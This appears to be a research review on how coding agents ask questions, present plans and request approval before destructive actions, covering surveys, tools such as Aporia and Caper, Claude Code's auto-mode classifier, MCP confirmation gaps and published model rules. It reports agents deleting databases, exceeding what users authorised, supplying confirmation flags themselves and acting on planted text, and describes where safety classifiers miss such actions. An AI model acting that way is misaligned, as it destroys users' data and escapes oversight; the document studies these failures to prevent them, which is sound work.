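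The most common reason respondents gave for stepping in while an agent is working was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and 51% stepped in because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, possibly because this happens less often. 38% said they do a task themselves when guiding and correcting an agent would take more work.

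Of the respondents who stepped in over misunderstandings, 66% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers want pauses where they have seen agents go wrong. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise if respondents who ticked many boxes in one list also ticked many in the next.

Developers differed a lot in how much independence they gave their agents across 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Consistent differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. An agent that asks every developer questions equally often would therefore probably annoy some and ask others too rarely.

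The percentages describe the survey's respondents, not developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates and those that failed attention checks or were completed too quickly. People may also react differently to a question in the middle of their work than they predict in a survey.

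A smaller survey suggests that many experienced developers want something between constant questions and none. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 developers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers also cite an experiment in which 81% of 48 participants preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

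The agent Hedwig uses a developer's earlier approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when to check in. Its creators compared it with Claude Code on two small programming tasks that required 11 file changes in total. For an invented cautious developer, a judge model rated check-ins as necessary for four of the changes. Hedwig stopped for all four and two others. Claude Code had the developer's preferences in its file of standing instructions, but stopped for only two of the four. For an invented permissive developer, no check-ins were necessary, but Hedwig still made four while Claude Code made none. No real developers took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would tolerate Hedwig's extra stops.

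### Interruptions during ordinary work

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how professional developers responded to interruptions while working on their own projects. The researchers added an assistant to Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, for five days of normal use in May and June 2025. Fifteen developers completed the surveys. The usage data came from 18 machines, only 8 of which were still active on the fifth day.

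When a developer asked the editor's AI to change some code, a language model checked whether the request was ambiguous, such as one asking for a fix without including the error. If it was, a small banner near the cursor offered help, which the developer could open, dismiss or ignore. The assistant also offered help after a developer rejected an AI edit or committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history).

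The assistant offered help in response to ambiguous requests 35 times. Developers opened the help in 46% of these cases, dismissed it in 23% and ignored it in 31%. They opened it after 52% of 155 commits. After 39 rejected edits, they opened it 31% of the time and dismissed it 62% of the time. Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers are most receptive at natural breaks in their work.

The contrast between commits and rejected edits supports that conclusion, but the contrast between commits and ambiguous requests is weak. If developers had opened the help two more times after an ambiguous request, the rate would have been 51%. The 35 cases also came from at most 18 machines, so a few people's habits could have changed the result considerably.

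Developers who opened the banner saw suggestions for better code, each with an explanation and an example, rather than a question about what they had meant. The 46% therefore measures interest in help after a vague request. Developers might respond more often to a question that the agent needs answered before it can continue. A dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the offer was poor. In earlier trials, seven JetBrains developers often rejected suggestions because they were switching to another task.

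Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant started the exchange, and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. But the difference may have little to do with timing, because the assistant's own suggestions were mostly ready-made changes, while 42% of the suggestions developers requested were example code that they had to adapt.

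A developer loses little time by ignoring a banner, but a question that interrupts her other work can delay that work by much longer than she spends answering. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite Meyer and colleagues (2024) for recovery times of 10–15 minutes after an interruption to bug fixing and 30–60 minutes after an interruption to architecture or security work. They don't explain how Meyer and colleagues measured recovery. A developer who is already watching an agent would presumably lose less time.

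These figures would change part of the earlier backup example, which assumed that a question takes five minutes. Asking after a check that found nothing wrong reduced the expected loss by 10.8 minutes, so a 15-minute question would no longer be worthwhile. If the agent couldn't check, asking would be worthwhile even at 60 minutes, because the total would be 60 + 12 = 72 minutes, compared with 120 for proceeding on the assumption. When interruptions take a lot of time, an agent therefore has good reason to look things up first, but not to guess about something serious.

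An agent that never asks questions can still disrupt a developer's work, because a developer who doesn't trust it to ask may keep stopping to check what it is doing. Bui and Evangelopoulos also cite Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues (2018), who studied 4,910 tasks by 17 developers and found that interrupting oneself can be more disruptive than an interruption from outside.

### Aporia: design decisions as questions

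*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, Aporia, that makes questions the main way of working with an agent. Aporia reads the user's goal and the existing code, then generates yes-or-no questions about how a new feature should behave. It shows five at a time because people in early trials felt overwhelmed by more and had to wait when there were fewer.

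In the researchers' example, a developer is building a website for managing papers submitted to a conference, and any user can currently see every detail of every paper. He asks for access control, and one of the questions that appear is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Clicking it opens arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. The question reminds him that reviewers shouldn't learn the authors' names either, so he answers yes and adds that requirement in a comment.

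His answer becomes an entry in the Decision Bank, a list that he can consult and edit at any time. Aporia also writes tests for the decision, each with a one-line summary such as:

`reviewer_a (assigned to papers 2 & 3) + GET /papers/3 -> 200`

This test checks that a reviewer assigned to paper 3 can open its page. Once the developer is satisfied with his decisions, he tells Aporia to implement the feature, and it runs the tests as it works.

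Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia with Claude Code in a study of six professional programmers and eight students. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each participant had 25 minutes with each tool to add either access control or a ranked list of eligible reviewers to a conference website. The researchers varied the order and called the tools Assistant-1 and Assistant-2 to reduce bias.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in reply to questions. The design partly explains this, since every answered question counted as a decision and Claude Code asked questions only occasionally.

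Participants' understanding of what they had built was a more informative measure. After each task, they described the rules of their feature without looking at the code, and the researchers compared the descriptions with what the code did. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let those users open the paper's PDF.

| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
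| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Rules the participant described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Share of those rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the participant didn't mention | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Each person used both tools, which makes 14 participants more informative than two separate groups of seven. But there were few errors to compare, roughly half a wrong rule per person with Aporia and one and a quarter with Claude Code. After adjusting for task and order, Kasibatla and colleagues estimate that contradictions were 79% less likely with Aporia, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 92%. They treat several answers from one person as independent, so the true range is probably wider. The difference in unmentioned rules could easily be due to chance.

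The study also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the Decision Bank, which participants rated as the most useful part. They often returned to it to remember what they had decided. Few paid much attention to the tests.

One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website had no data on mentoring or funding. Four participants found some questions irrelevant. But even with the extra questions, ratings of mental effort and frustration over 25 minutes didn't differ significantly between the tools.

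The researchers chose open-ended tasks with many decisions to make, which suit a tool that asks questions. They don't claim the approach would help with bug fixes or other small, well-defined jobs, and many participants said they would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits. The study also doesn't show whether people who answered Aporia's questions would still understand their software better a month later, or whether they would keep answering carefully.

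### Plans for spreadsheet tasks

Many agents can write a plan for the user to review before they change anything. In February 2026, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues tested this kind of plan mode with 24 spreadsheet users (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026). Participants made a personal budget and a weekly schedule, or used tables of data to choose a film and plan a holiday. None of the tasks involved software development.

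Each participant did one task in plan mode and one in act mode, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In act mode, the agent started editing immediately. In plan mode, it could first ask clarifying questions in the chat, and then it proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The participant could change the plan, run all of it, or run it up to a chosen step. Participants had about 15 minutes per task.

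The researchers recorded what led participants to state each requirement, such as a category of expenses or a particular chart. The table gives the average number of requirements per task.

| When the participant stated the requirement | Plan mode | Act mode |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Unprompted | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In reply to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| After seeing a plan | 0.7 | – |
| After seeing the edited spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

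Plan mode mostly affected when people said what they wanted. They stated nearly the same number of new requirements in both modes (6.5 and 6.4), but gave more detail about them in plan mode, mainly in answer to questions. In act mode, they looked at the result before asking for changes.

The spreadsheets made in plan mode and act mode had similar features. Plan mode took longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8), although participants spent fewer turns on corrections. Most participants still preferred it and said it gave them more control. Those who stated many requirements at the start tended to prefer act mode, because they had less to gain from questions.

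Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their tutorial explained the plan-mode interface in more detail, which may have influenced these preferences. They work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel. The study had 24 participants and four quite different tasks, so it could also have missed modest differences in spreadsheet quality.

The lack of a clear difference in results is less surprising for a budget than it would be for a database. A user can spot a missing expense category and request it in a few seconds. Many programming mistakes are harder to spot or undo, so time spent on a plan could be worth much more in programming.

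### What plans and questions each bring out

When an agent asks the user to decide one open point, she may state preferences she hadn't thought to mention. Participants in the spreadsheet study answered 88 of the 99 questions they received. However, an agent can only ask about points it recognises as open.

A plan can also show choices that the agent did not treat as uncertain. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for a household budget, answers the agent's questions, and then notices that the plan includes a category for debt payments, which she doesn't need. The agent had not asked about debts, but the plan lets her remove the category before it appears in the spreadsheet.

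The user still has to notice the mistake. Kasibatla and colleagues imagine the conference developer using an ordinary planning agent, which mentions somewhere in its long plan that authors won't learn who reviewed their papers. He accepts the plan without realising that he could also hide the authors' names from reviewers. If the agent had asked about this, he would have had to decide. The example is hypothetical, but it fits the spreadsheet study, in which only 10 of 24 participants changed the first plan at all.

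The questions came before the plans, so users had already supplied much of what a plan might have prompted them to say. The table therefore doesn't show that questions are about six times as useful as plans. Kumar and colleagues would have needed a version with plans but no questions to measure the effect of plans alone.

In the staging example, a developer who read "Delete `staging_old` and `staging_2024`" in a plan could see if a target was wrong. Like an approval request, the plan wouldn't show that the agent was relying on a backup unless it listed that assumption. A short plan is easier to read but leaves out more assumptions, and Kumar and colleagues told their agent to omit technical details.

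Their agent combined the two methods. If a user left a question unanswered, the agent didn't ask again but chose an answer itself and showed that assumption in the plan. The user could skip questions she didn't care about and still correct a bad guess before it had any effect. This works for the colour of a chart, but an agent that has asked whether a backup exists shouldn't proceed just because the user didn't answer.

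### Plan modes and question formats in products

Kumar and colleagues also compared the plan modes of four coding tools in June 2026. All four asked clarifying questions, let the user switch the mode on and off, and kept the agent from editing code during planning. They differed in how they presented the questions and the plan.

| Tool | How it asks questions | Plan stays visible |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
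| Claude Code | Multiple choice | No |
| Cursor | Multiple choice | Yes |
| VS Code's agent mode | Ordinary text in the chat | Yes |
| Cline | Ordinary text in the chat | No |

These products change often, so some details may already be out of date.

Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, and recognising a good option is easier than describing one. Early versions of Aporia required users to write out every answer, but the researchers switched to yes-or-no questions with an optional comment because these took less effort. The comment field let the conference developer add something the question hadn't covered. If an agent asked only whether to delete `staging_old` or `staging_2024`, a hurried developer might pick one when she wanted to keep both. An option to delete neither, or space to write her own answer, would make that mistake less likely.

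Fang and colleagues offer a plugin for Claude Code that shows developers the choices an agent hasn't settled and the alternatives for each. They haven't yet tested how it affects developers' effort or code quality over longer sessions.

Six of the 24 spreadsheet users tried running a plan only up to a chosen step when they had a control for it. None of the four tools had such a control, but a developer can get much the same result by telling the agent where to stop. For the staging task, she could have it list the databases, look for backups and then stop, so that she can read what it found before deciding whether it should delete anything.

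## Approval requests before risky actions

An approval request lets a developer object to one action just before it runs, while a plan lets her object before the work starts. For the deletion of `staging_old`, the model can write the request itself, or the harness can issue one if no rule already allows the command. The tool's *server*, the program that carries out the deletion, can also hold the call until a person confirms it.

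A model requests approval only when it recognizes a reason to ask, and in the experiment by Ji and colleagues, danger alone rarely prompted agents to do so. A harness or server can instead require approval under a fixed rule. The developer then sees the command even if the agent never considered whether a backup exists, and she may remember that the server isn't backed up.

An approval request works only if the person approving it reads it and can see the mistake in it. Grigorev let `terraform destroy` run because he and the agent were both wrong about what the command would delete.

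### Whether people read the requests

The main objection to approval requests is that people who receive many of them stop paying attention, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for developing auto mode and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

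A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose two developers each receive 100 requests, three of which would do damage, and each approves 97. One reads them all and refuses the three damaging ones. The other refuses three harmless commands because they look unfamiliar, and approves the damaging ones.

Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of permission requests. That comparison is weak because a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it over any one of them.

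Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

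The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. The overall rate is harder to apply to ordinary work. The testers used a test environment with nothing of their own in it, and a developer might look harder at a command aimed at her own database. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and she might miss one that looks ordinary, such as a command that deletes the wrong staging database. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and its account of the experiment leaves out how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused. Those figures matter because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

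Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people seem to save their attention for riskier requests.

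Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without a close look. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who inspect *diffs*, line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions unread, so approval requests may get the least attention where agents do the most on their own.

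*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in code review. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. They may have become less attentive or learned which changes they could trust.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 of the reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

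### What auto mode does in place of asking

Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode instead lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since version control makes those edits easy to review. It sends most other actions to the classifier model, including shell commands that no narrower rule allows.

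The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags the action, it reviews it again with more reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a bad action. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

Anthropic gives two examples that resemble the staging request. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete remote branches that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block that too, since the job could belong to someone else.

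When the harness blocks an action, it normally reports the block to the agent, not the user. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user for permission, so a block can lead to a question the agent would not otherwise have asked. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. It can misread an ambiguous instruction just as the agent did, for example by taking "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission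 to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier may also lack a crucial fact because it doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands. If a listing shows that `staging_old` shares a volume with production, the classifier receives only the command that requested the listing. Anthropic has closed one such gap by giving the classifier the state of the project before any Git command that could discard unsaved work.

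Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

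### When the harness and the server rely on each other

Many agents connect to outside tools through a standard called the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP). An MCP server can label a tool as destructive. It can also send the user a question, but only if the harness supports passing it on. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't specify whether a server should go ahead or stop when the harness can't pass on its question.

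This makes it easy for each side to leave the check to the other. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect the harness to ask. Another server, from MCP's official registry, asks for confirmation before it deletes a database, but it can't detect whether the harness has already asked, and it proceeds if the harness can't relay the question. Cline and LibreChat, two popular harnesses, neither relay such questions nor ask before tool calls by default. A developer who connected either of them to that server would lose the database without seeing the confirmation request built into the server.

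Yao and colleagues examined the code of 1,000 projects from the registry and estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval: 82% to 95%). Some of these tools carry a warning label, which has no effect unless the harness acts on it. Another 8.9% require a setting such as `confirm=true`, which the model can supply itself. When the researchers had agents delete a test note through such a tool, the model supplied the setting itself in all five programs that let the call through. Under 1% of destructive tools prompt a person for confirmation.

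The estimate counts tools, not how often people use them, and "destructive" includes sending messages and moving money. Language models did most of the labelling and sometimes counted reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The researchers' keyword search also missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 projects that they checked in full, so the estimate relies heavily on those 40. Leaving out any one of these projects changes the estimate only slightly, to between 87% and 91%.

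Whether anyone sees a request therefore usually depends on the harness. Of 41 popular open-source programs that connect to MCP tools, 32 had no approval step by default. These included 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents. When Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share to 47.5%.

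A stricter default would close most of the gap. If every harness asked about any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share for the 25 applications would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also receive far more needless requests. Among tools that sounded destructive but weren't, the share that triggers a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The extra requests could make users less attentive to the important ones.

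### Showing the reviewer what an action would do

A harness can also make each request more informative. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who reviewed requests from an agent working with email, documents and purchases. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which seems acceptable unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices.

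Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the requests were for actions that would have broken a limit the user had set.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
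| The exact action, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence view quoted the user's limit, showed the exact action and described its effect in plain words, with links to the steps that supported the description. For the invoices, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and that the auditor would receive it. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the limit.

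Reviewers with more information approved fewer unsafe requests but refused slightly more legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The consequence view contained the same facts as the log, and its further advantage was uncertain: after adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

The unsafe requests came from agents misled by planted text, though a reviewer would face much the same decision if the agent had misunderstood the limit. A bigger difference from ordinary work is that half the requests were unsafe. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers' error rates stayed the same, reviewers using the consequence view would stop about three more unsafe requests than those using the short description. They would also wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend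 nearly five more hours reading. That wouldn't be worthwhile for routine edits, but it would be if a harness used the consequence view only for actions that could destroy data.

### Running the command in a copy first

A person or classifier reviewing a command may not be able to tell from its text alone what it will do. For example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, which could be only the build folder or also the source code and its history.

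Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose running the command before deciding whether to approve it. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the developer survey.) Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated workspace in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. It lists the important effects, such as changed files and attempted network connections, and gives the list to a language model along with the user's request.
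4. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB and there was no backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

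The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch, and paired each with a harmless version that uses the same command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without approval, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. When its approver did not see the list of effects, the harm rate rose to 17.6% and the share of harmless versions blocked rose to 61.8%.

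These tasks target the weakness that Caper addresses, so auto mode would probably do better on everyday work. The test also ran auto mode with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic describes. The gap was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, some with planted instructions, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper.

Restoring the snapshot can't undo changes outside the container, so Caper turns off the network while the command runs. Caper could show what a command would do to a database file in the project folder. But if `staging_old` were on a remote server, as the PocketOS volume was, Caper would record only a failed connection attempt. A copy of the workspace also wouldn't show whether another team uses the data.

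### One deletion, shown two ways

Suppose the agent has decided to delete `staging_old`, and the harness asks the developer to approve this command:

`dropdb --host=db2 staging_old`

She can check the name and the server. She approves because she had an old staging database in mind and the name contains "old". Nothing in the command would remind her of a backup or the other team's tests.

A more informative request for the same deletion could look like this, with invented details:

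| Item | What the request shows |
| :--- | :--- |
| Your instruction | "clean up the old staging database" |
| Action | Permanently delete the database `staging_old` (14 tables, 3.2 GB) |
| Other possible matches | `staging_2024` |
| Environment | Staging, on a server that production also uses |
| Last used | Today at 02:00, by the account `nightly_tests` |
| Backup | None found in the backup service |

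The developer now has two reasons to refuse. She can tell the agent to make a backup first and ask the other team about its tests. Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear whether a refusal applies to one action or to the whole approach. Here, "not until there is a backup" would let the agent delete the database after backing it up, while "don't delete any databases" would require it to find another approach.

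The harness should fill in these lines from its own read-only checks, because an agent writing them could repeat the assumption that caused the problem, such as that nightly backups exist. If a check fails, the request should show "unknown" rather than omit the line. Hossain and colleagues likewise took their evidence from a record of the agent's actions and marked missing evidence as missing.

In the earlier backup example, deleting the database without checking or asking had an expected loss of 120 minutes, and a request that shows only the bare command does not reduce that. If the developer notices the last line of the detailed request 90% of the time, the expected loss falls to 12 minutes. If she notices it only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss is still about 104 minutes, but the 16 minutes saved are far more than the time it takes to read six lines.

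## What published rules tell agents to do

An agent may stop before deleting a database because a written rule requires it. AI companies train their models on published documents that describe how the models should behave. Harness developers add rules in the prompt, and users add their own in files such as AGENTS.md. These rules differ on when an agent should ask and when it should proceed on an assumption.

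### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as working out what people want instead of just carrying out their literal words.

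In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the spec's new text with the old. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the readings if it can. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Covering every reading works well for a written answer, but an agent can't both keep and delete `staging_old`. It could still cover the readings by listing what it would remove under each.

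OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says a model working as an agent is "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new version of the Spec, in which someone wants help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. An agent deleting something would have to do this before it acts.

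OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) assigns each of its rules a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation. A user can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. In one of the spec's examples, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing.

The October 2026 revision moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports a Claude model's opinion that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do. The principle still gives some protection at user level, because a developer who writes "just get it done" hasn't explicitly told the agent to ignore side effects.

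Under a related rule with root authority, the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that found a server full of made-up customer names might conclude that nothing on it mattered. The model also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that isn't allowed to run `dropdb` shouldn't write a script that runs it.

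The 2025 version treated misunderstandings as a separate risk from mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task. OpenAI gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such misunderstandings, the model was supposed to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. The 2026 version puts both risks under failures that originate with the model, though Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. The distinction is useful because a clarifying question can correct a misunderstanding but would not have caught the stray `~/` that erased a user's home directory.

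He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Deciding whether to ask about an old database is one of those difficult cases.

### Anthropic's constitution and the prompting guides

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. In the staging example, deleting every database with "old" in its name would be too literal, and reorganising the company's servers would be too liberal.

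Anthropic also wants Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, because abandoning work halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. For instance, a half-migrated database may work with neither the old program nor the new one. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while a question is unanswered, and take particular care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to the value-of-information rule, but it leaves the model to estimate whether a pause is worthwhile.

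Both companies also publish guides for developers writing their own agent prompts, and some of the sample prompts give quite different advice. OpenAI's August 2025 guide for GPT-5 includes a prompt for making the model more persistent, which tells the agent to choose the most reasonable assumption when it is uncertain, proceed, and document the assumption afterwards, rather than hand the task back. Anthropic's guide for its Claude 4 models includes one prompt that tells the agent to act by default and use its tools to find missing details, and another that tells it to wait until the user clearly asks for changes before making any.

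Documenting an assumption afterwards is sensible when an agent is choosing a file name, but terrible when it is working on a database without a backup. OpenAI's guide partly deals with this by advising developers to set a lower threshold for asking before a file deletion than before a search. But that advice is separate from the persistence prompt, so a developer who copied only the prompt would have told her agent not to ask before either action.

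### A full set of rules for risky actions

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, March 2026) includes the complete prompts of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. One prompt, which covers only risky actions, tells the agent to consider how reversible an action is and its blast radius. The agent may freely edit local files and run tests. It should describe any action that is destructive, hard to reverse or likely to affect shared systems, and ask for confirmation before taking it.

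The prompt lists examples of what needs confirmation:

| Kind of action | Examples |
| :--- | :--- |
| Destructive | Deleting files or branches, dropping database tables, killing processes, overwriting uncommitted changes |
| Hard to reverse | Force-pushing, `git reset --hard`, amending published commits, removing or downgrading packages, changing the automated build and release process |
| Visible to others | Pushing code, opening, closing or commenting on issues and proposed changes, sending messages, posting to outside services, changing shared infrastructure or permissions |

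Approval for one action doesn't carry over to other contexts: "authorization stands for the scope specified, not beyond". A developer who allows the agent to delete one test branch hasn't allowed it to delete the others next week. If she explicitly asks the agent to work more autonomously, it may act without asking her to confirm, but it should still pay attention to risks.

The remaining rules cover obstacles and surprises. The agent shouldn't take a destructive action as a shortcut around a problem, or bypass a safety check with an option such as `--no-verify`. If it finds unfamiliar files or branches, it should investigate before deleting them, since they may be the user's unfinished work. It should resolve conflicts between two versions of a file instead of discarding one, and find out which program holds a lock file before removing it.

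The rule against shortcuts in OpenDev's prompt describes the PocketOS incident almost exactly, and the prompt would also have forbidden the deletion as a destructive action without confirmation. But Crane's agent already had safety rules, so better wording might not have prevented the deletion of the database.

In Bui's harness, the prompt is the first of five layers of protection. The others restrict which tools each agent can use, request approval while the agent runs, check commands before they execute, and let users add scripts that block particular actions. The harness rejects a few catastrophic commands, such as `rm -rf /`, even if the user wants to run them.

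Other parts of OpenDev keep the agent from stalling, but they also work against careful asking and remove chances to notice a mistake. A separate prompt forbids the agent to announce an action without calling the tool in the same response, so if the action needs no approval, the user gets no time to object to a stated assumption. After five or more read-only steps in a row, the harness reminds the agent to stop exploring, though an agent looking for a backup may need more than five. The harness also automatically answers "yes" to any question from certain `npm` commands.

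### Freeing disk space when nobody knows about backups

Suppose a developer writes "free up some disk space on db2". The agent finds 6 GB of software packages that the server could download again, and a 40 GB export of last year's customer database. Nothing it has read shows whether another copy of the export exists. The table gives an interpretation of how each set of rules would apply.

| Rules | Downloaded packages | Customer export |
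| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Delete them and report it | Ask, or offer something safer, such as moving the file to another disk |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Delete them, since the request plainly covers them | Ask before deleting, and carry on with the packages in the meantime |
| OpenAI's persistence prompt, August 2025, used alone | Delete them and report it | Delete it if it appears unused, and record that assumption afterwards |
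| OpenDev's action-safety prompt, March 2026 | Ask first | Ask first, even if the user has already approved deleting the packages |

The first two sets of rules let the agent use its judgment, so it doesn't have to ask the developer a pointless question about the packages. But an agent that assumes there is a backup could delete the export under any of the first three sets.

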